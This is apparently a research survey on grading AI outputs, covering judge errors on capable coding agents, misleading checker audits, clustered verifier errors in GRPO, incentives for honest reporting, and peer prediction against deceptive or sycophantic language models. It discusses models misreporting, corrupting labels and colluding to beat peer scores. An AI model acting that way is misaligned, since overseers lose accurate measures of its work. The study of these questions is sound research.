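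More capable models can also be harder to grade. Li compared 35 coding agents on 250 issues, using the projects' tests as the reference. On the same issues, the judges accepted failing patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failing patches from the other half. The comparison doesn't show that capability caused the difference, and some patches may have failed because of faulty tests.

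Some teams monitor a judge by having it score the same saved answers every week. Li points out that this can reveal changes in the judge, but not whether it makes more mistakes on a new model's answers.

Correcting the new model's scores with the judge's old error rates can make things worse. Suppose the judge passed 90% of good changes and 60% of bad ones when the team calibrated it on the old model. The new model's bad changes are more convincing, and the judge passes 70% of them. If half of each model's changes are good, the judge passes 75% of the old model's changes and 80% of the new one's, so the new model appears 5 points better. The standard correction subtracts the old false-acceptance rate and divides by the difference between the old pass rates for good and bad changes:

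(0.80 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) ≈ 0.67

After this correction, the new model appears to be right 67% of the time, 17 points better than the old one, even though there is no real difference between them. Li found the same effect in real comparisons between successive versions of agents. The correction raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate.

Li therefore recommends auditing a sample of both versions' current outputs. The judge's verdicts saved little auditing, narrowing the average confidence interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points with 80 audited tasks. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

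### How success makes a good checker look bad

Auditing current outputs creates a different problem if the team scores one component against the overall label. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks where success requires both F and M, with a checker that tests only F. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, F means the model put its final answer in a box, and M means the answer is correct.

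The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the checker ranks successes above failures. It is the probability that the checker gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose the checker of F is perfect and scores every answer 1 if it is in a box and 0 if it isn't. Every success scores 1. Failures without a box score 0, so the success always wins the comparison. Failures with a box also score 1, which is a tie. If q is the share of failures that already satisfy F, then:

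AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

During training, the share of answers the model boxed rose from 42% to 98%, and the share of its failures that were boxed rose from about 16% to 96%. The perfect checker's AUC therefore fell from 0.922 to 0.519, although it made no mistakes and the model's success rate more than doubled. A learned checker's AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.506, but it still ranked successes above unboxed failures 99.5% of the time.

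By then, the AUC could not be used to judge how well the checker did its job. An AUC of 0.92 with q at 0.16 implies that the checker ranks successes above unboxed failures at least 90% of the time, but an AUC of 0.51 with q at 0.96 is compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%.

A worse checker can score higher on the audit than a better one. In another test, models designed engines that had to be feasible (F) and meet a target for mass (M). A learned checker of feasibility was slightly worse than a perfect one at ranking successes above infeasible designs, but its scores also contained a little information about mass. Cieślak and Łubiński calculate that such a checker scores higher than the perfect one once q exceeds 0.64. In the trained model's designs, q was 0.97, and the learned checker scored 0.532 on the audit, compared with 0.515 for the perfect one.

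A hybrid label with an all-must-pass rule has the same structure. If a coding model learns to pass the hidden tests almost every time, nearly all its remaining failures will be ones the auditor or the peer caught. The tests will then look useless when scored against the overall label, even if they would still catch any broken code.

#### Retraining on the wrong signal

A team that sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on the model's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this kind of retraining on programs for processing heart recordings, where F meant that a program was valid and kept within a device's limits on time and memory. The table shows how well each checker separated programs that satisfied F from those that didn't, among outputs from before the generating model's training. Models from the Llama and Phi families wrote the programs, and each checker was either a small neural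 network or a set of decision trees.

| Checker | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| Retrained on correct labels for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus outputs from before training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining on overall success teaches the checker to predict M as well as F. Using the correct labels for F avoids this, but the latest outputs may contain almost no failures of F to learn from. Adding an equal number of older outputs prevented the damage in every setting.

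Cieślak and Łubiński also simulated a rule that retrained the checker on overall success whenever its AUC fell by at least 0.05. The rule retrained all four checkers, even though they were still perfect. When the retrained checkers helped choose the best of 16 programs, the share of choices that broke the device's limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%, and the success rate fell from 53.0% to 49.1%. A rule that tested for F directly on a fixed set of outputs would have retrained none of the checkers.

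The fix is to audit the checker on cases that violate F and to keep such cases in the training data. Collecting them from the model's current outputs can take a lot of labelling. To find 100, a team has to label about 120 failed answers when q is 0.16, but about 2,500 when q is 0.96. If the model no longer violates F, labelling its current outputs won't find any.

The team can instead save old failures and mix them into test sets in known proportions. Suppose the checker's AUC is 0.90 on a set where 20% of failures satisfy F, and 0.60 on a set where 80% do. Let a be its AUC against failures that violate F and c its AUC against those that satisfy it:

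0.8a + 0.2c = 0.90
0.2a + 0.8c = 0.60

The solution is a = 1 and c = 0.5, so the checker is perfectly accurate on its own task but provides no information about M. This works only if both sets draw on the same stored failures. Old failures may also stop resembling those a newer model would produce, so the team needs to update the collection deliberately.

The formula holds for any checker, but the evidence on retraining comes from small checkers and a component with exact rules. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a large language model as a judge or test the method during reinforcement learning.

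### Errors that arrive in groups

Many developers train models on automatic verdicts with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, the method samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others':

advantage = (reward − group's average reward)/(group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight answers are correct. If the verifier, the program that checks the answers, judges all eight accurately, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If it wrongly rejects one correct answer, that answer's advantage becomes −0.77 and training makes the answer less likely. If it rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from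 the verdicts.

The effect of an error rate depends on how the errors are spread over the groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi) reports that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how verifier errors cluster. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and four rule-based verifiers compared them with the reference answers. The correlation between errors on answers to the same problem was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560). By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight answers to a problem give as much information about the verifier's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70 independent ones.

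| Form of the answer | Correlation of errors within a group |
|---|---|
| Number with a unit | 0.00 |
| Small number | 0.38 |
| Fraction | 0.47 |
| Algebraic or other symbolic expression | 0.59 |
| Interval or list of coordinates | 0.66 |
| Square root | 0.69 |

One likely cause is that correct answers to the same problem tend to have the same form, so a verifier that can't read fractions will reject all of them when the answer is a fraction. But Xin warns that shared difficulty could produce the same pattern, because if verifiers make more mistakes on hard problems, errors will cluster by problem even when they are independent within each one. The study doesn't separate these explanations. A partial run with a larger model gave a correlation of 0.657, but that model also ran in a compressed format, so its size may not explain the result.

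Adding verifiers does not address this dependence. The nine judges in Kohli's panel made correlated errors when grading the same answer. Here, a single grader's errors are correlated across several answers, and those answers would still share a problem and often a form if a panel graded them. A verifier that can read fractions is worth adding because it would remove those particular errors, but the panel's remaining errors could cluster in the same way. Xin's four verifiers were also too similar for switching between them to matter much. Any two disagreed about the sign of at least one answer's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

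Sampling more answers to the same problem doesn't help much either. With a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as about 1.9 independent ones. The correlation affects audits as well as training. A team that estimates a verifier's error rate from 4,800 answers, eight per problem, has about as much information as 1,020 independent answers would provide, and its margin of error is more than twice as wide as the usual formula gives. The team would learn more from one answer to each of 4,800 different problems.

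## When is a further source worth adding?

A new source can strengthen the incentive to report honestly, because it can check things the existing label misses. It can also give the graded party another way to influence the label. Both effects depend on the sources already in use, so the same source can be valuable in one hybrid label and useless or harmful in another.

### What a source adds

Della Penna measures the benefit with a logarithmic score. Suppose a coding model forecasts the label of each change it submits, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurs. If it rightly gives one label a probability of 80% and reports that, it scores −0.72 on average. If it conceals this forecast and always reports fifty-fifty, it scores −1, so honest reporting improves its score by an average of 0.28 bits per change.

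More generally, let s be the graded party's signal, meaning what it privately knows, and let R be a less informative report that it could submit instead of revealing s. If the team adds a source V to the existing label Y and scores forecasts of both, the reward for revealing s instead of submitting R rises by:

I(V; s | Y, R)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much knowing s improves predictions of V for someone who already knows Y and R. It depends on what the graded party might leave out. Suppose the model knows whether its change works and whether the code is readable, and R reveals only whether it works. A second set of tests adds no reward for revealing whether the code is readable, however accurate the tests are, because their results don't depend on readability. An auditor's opinion of the code does add some reward.

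Della Penna gives no numerical examples, but they can be calculated with standard formulas. In the table, s is "good" or "bad" with equal probability, and R carries no information. In the first three rows, Y and V each match s 80% of the time.

| New source V | Y alone | V alone | Y and V together | Added by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Y | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Errors independent of Y's | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.18 bits |
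| Errors correlated with Y's (0.375) | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.37 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Useful only beside Y | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row can arise from an ordinary blind comparison. Suppose a peer sees the old and new code in random order and always prefers the better version. V records whether the peer preferred the version it saw first, and Y records which version came first. Neither record alone gives any information about whether the new code is better, but the two together determine the answer.

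This is the exclusive-or structure of Della Penna's two-bit counterexample, so separate checks can miss useful information as well as leakage. A team that tested the two records separately and kept only sources that were informative alone would discard both.

Combining the verdicts into one label can lose part of the gain. The 0.18-bit gain in the second row applies when the model forecasts both verdicts. If the team instead uses a single label that passes only when both verdicts pass, that label gives 0.33 bits of information about s, so the new source adds only 0.05 bits.

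These figures are also averages, whereas a guarantee of honesty depends on the smallest margin over all situations and misreports. If the model may report any probability, that margin is close to zero, because reporting 79% instead of an honest 80% lowers the expected payment by only about 0.0004 bits. The team can fix this by allowing only a few distinct reports. If the only choices are 80% and 20%, the wrong one lowers the expected payment by 1.2 bits, and the payments differ by at most 2 bits. Rescaling the payments to between 0 and 1 gives an honest margin of 0.6.

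### Setting the gain against the leakage

With γ for the honest margin, counted in payments alone, honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy if:

γ > D + 2Lε

As before, the required margin is D + 2Lε, where D is the graded party's outside interest and 2Lε accounts for leakage. Suppose L = 1, the outside interest is 0.10, and the existing label has a margin of 0.30 and a leakage of 0.08. The required margin is then 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, and the label exceeds this by 0.04. The team is considering four additions, with figures invented for illustration.

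| Addition | Added margin | Added leakage | New margin | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the hidden tests | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Peer that reads only the code | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Peer that also reads the model's summary | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Peer that also reads the test results | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

A source improves the balance only if the margin it adds is more than 2L times the leakage it adds. The near-copy uses half of the spare margin and adds no benefit. The peer that reads the summary is the most informative of the four, but adding it removes the guarantee.

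A separate audit of the peer that reads the test results might find a leakage of only 0.01. The table should list the increase in the whole label's leakage from adding this peer, and measuring that requires a joint audit.

Della Penna calls integrity a "threshold good". If a label falls short of the condition by 0.10, a source that closes 0.06 of the gap provides no guarantee, so the team should look for the cheapest combination that closes all of it. If every such combination costs more than honest reports are worth, the team shouldn't pay for reports through this label. Once a label meets the condition, more margin doesn't strengthen the guarantee, but it protects against measurement errors. In the example, underestimating the leakage by 0.02 would use up the 0.04 margin.

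The threshold applies only to the guarantee. A source can make a label more accurate even if the label still falls short of the threshold, and a real model may never find the most advantageous misreport.

### When larger payments help

Instead of adding a source, a team can pay more. Because the cost of leakage grows with the payments and the outside interest doesn't, multiplying every payment by c changes the condition to:

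c × (γ − 2Lε) > D

In the example, the margin after leakage is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. If the outside interest were 0.42 instead of 0.10, the team could outbid it by more than tripling the payments.

But if the leakage were 0.20, it could reduce a margin of 0.30 by 0.40. In the worst case, misreporting would earn 0.10 of the fee more than honest reporting, which is $20 on a $200 fee and $200 on a $2,000 fee. Raising the fee makes corrupting the label more profitable, because the corrupted label also decides the larger fee.

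Larger payments can secure honesty only if the ratio of γ to 2Lε, which Della Penna calls the integrity ratio, is above 1. For the peer that reads the model's summary, the ratio is 0.37/0.28, or about 1.3, so raising all payments by 12% would restore the guarantee. If the ratio is below 1, the team has to change the sources or how it uses them.

### Paying for agreement between peers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that auditing a few cases and paying peers for agreement on the rest can require more audits than ignoring whether peers agree. A team might consider such a scheme because peers can grade far more work than trusted auditors can.

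In the model, students grade each other's essays, and teaching assistants can reliably grade some of them. Reading an essay takes effort, but the model assumes that noticing its length or formatting takes none. It also assumes that every student notices the same thing and that this is unrelated to the essay's quality. Two schemes reward students for matching the teaching assistant on the essays the assistant checks. On the other essays, one scheme rewards agreement with peers and the other gives everyone a constant reward.

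The theorem applies if, with no checks, all the students grading by the same glance is a stable outcome with higher rewards than all grading honestly, even if reading took no effort. The peer scheme then needs at least as many checks to make honesty the most rewarding outcome for everyone as the constant scheme needs to make honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues show that every general-purpose peer scheme they knew of meets the theorem's condition, under fairly mild assumptions about the free signal and the scoring.

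For example, suppose half the essays deserve to pass, reading one takes effort that a student values at 0.1, and students who read are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each payment is the rate of agreement on the same essay minus the rate of agreement between different essays, so passing everything earns nothing. On checked essays, reading earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and a glance earns 0. If students receive a constant payment for unchecked essays, reading is worthwhile only when the check rate p is above one third, since 0.3p must exceed 0.1.

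Now suppose unchecked essays pay for agreement. Two students who read agree 68% of the time and each earn 0.18. Two students who both grade by formatting always agree and each earn 0.5. Honest grading is more profitable for the group only if:

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0.5(1 − p)

This requires a check rate above 68%. The result depends on how the students who don't read choose their grades.

| How students grade without reading | Checks needed if the rest pay a constant | Checks needed if the rest pay for agreement |
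|---|---|---|
| All use the same surface feature | 33% | 68% |
| Each guesses independently | 33% | 0% |

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) requires the expected peer payment to be zero when reports are independent. Peer payments therefore need reports that are related, but only through the quality of the work.

With a constant payment and enough checks, reading is a student's best choice even if nobody else reads. With peer payments and no checks, reading is best if the student expects the others to read, but not if the student expects them to guess or judge by formatting.

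#### The case for peer payments

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that peer payments make things worse. They rate a peer scheme by the share of tasks that a team would have to spot-check to motivate the same effort for the same money. In their simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with five workers per item and error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing task. When the target effort was moderately high, paying for simple agreement did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Peer schemes did much worse at low effort, because each worker's score depended on colleagues who were mostly guessing.

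Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreement. They pay workers by rank, as in a tournament, while Gao and colleagues add up a payment for each task. Gao and colleagues also fix the size of the spot-check payment, and doubling it in the essay example would reduce the required checks under the constant scheme from 33% to 17%. Finally, the theorem assumes that people who make no effort all see the same free signal, while in the simulation they guess independently.

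The last difference matters most for AI judges, which often share errors and can respond to the same surface cues. The simulation therefore doesn't answer Gao and colleagues' objection in the case where it matters most for hybrid labels. Xu and colleagues accept that the objection is serious where there are signals that take little effort to observe. They give the example of people labelling chatbot answers, who find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

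Evidence from people is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports an experiment where online workers were less truthful under peer payments than with no incentive to be truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment didn't test whether peer payments motivate careful work. Competition can also bias people's reports. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys studies in which employees marked down colleagues who were competing for the same promotion, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family.

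Spot checks have weaknesses too. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites work showing that annotators can collude to defeat check questions with known answers.

Some designs use peers to extend trusted checks. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that arranges students in layers. Assistants check the top layer, and peer comparison gives students in the lower layers an incentive to be honest. If the top layer's incentive is strong enough, honesty is the only stable outcome in every layer, but the students have to know which layer they are in.

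*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) instead makes the chance of a check depend on the grades that students report, which can direct checks toward suspicious patterns. Della Penna's guarantee for random audits doesn't apply here because it requires a check rate that reports can't influence. The payments themselves therefore have to make honest reporting the best choice.

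### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen use peers to train and evaluate language models without correct answers. An "expert" model predicts one model's answer (the target's), and the model being scored (the source) earns:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the source's score is 1 bit. When the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers.

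The training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

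In evaluation, peer scores distinguished honest from deceptive models best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. They still worked when those models were more than 100 times the expert's size, while ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so its predictions depend heavily on whether the source's answer is honest.

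The same effect makes strong experts a poor choice. The table shows the correlation between each method's score and whether an answer was correct. These correlations are low partly because correctness has only two values.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

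Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average peer scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher in an even split, but results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theory covers a single model that deviates, not a group that colludes. A model also has no reason to reveal information that only it has, because that information wouldn't help predict anyone else's answer. The proposed remedy for both problems is a large and varied group, which slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* describe as more a heuristic than a robust solution.

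The experiments used peer prediction instead of a judge, so they don't show how much peer prediction would add to a label that already includes tests and audits.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, took the peers from a single model. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of answers, each with a prediction of how the group would respond. The reward combined an information score, which favoured answers that were more common than the group predicted, with a prediction score, which favoured accurate predictions. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

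Mytsyk and colleagues then varied the parts of the reward. Without the prediction score, the improvement disappeared. The prediction score alone gave a smaller improvement than the two scores together. So the information score helped only when combined with the prediction score, much as the record of viewing order did in the blind comparison. But both scores came from the same group of answers and reward a model for reporting what it believes, so they can't correct a misconception that the whole group shares.

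### An experiment on adding sources

Della Penna proposes a similar experiment for complete hybrid labels. Researchers would add tests, audits, peer labels and outside outcomes one at a time, measuring how much information and leakage each one adds. At each step, they would also check whether the components are independent instead of auditing each one separately.

In the coding example, a team could measure information by planting defects and telling the coding model about some of them, so that the team knows what the model knows. It could then see how much this knowledge improves predictions of each new component. To measure leakage, the team would keep the code fixed and change only the model's summary.

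Adding sources in only one order could mislead the team. If the peer and the tests share errors, whichever is added second will appear less useful. If two sources are informative only together, the first one added will appear worthless and the second will appear to provide all the benefit. With four sources, the team can avoid this by comparing all fifteen possible combinations.

If the components run separately, the team can record all four verdicts on each change once and evaluate all fifteen combinations from the same data. But if the peer reads the test results, removing the tests also changes what the peer sees, so the team has to run the peer again without them.

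The comparison would also test the independence that Lemma 2 requires. If a combination clearly leaks more than the sum of its components' leakages, the components aren't independent. If it leaks less, they may still be dependent, because the particular combining rule might hide the dependence.
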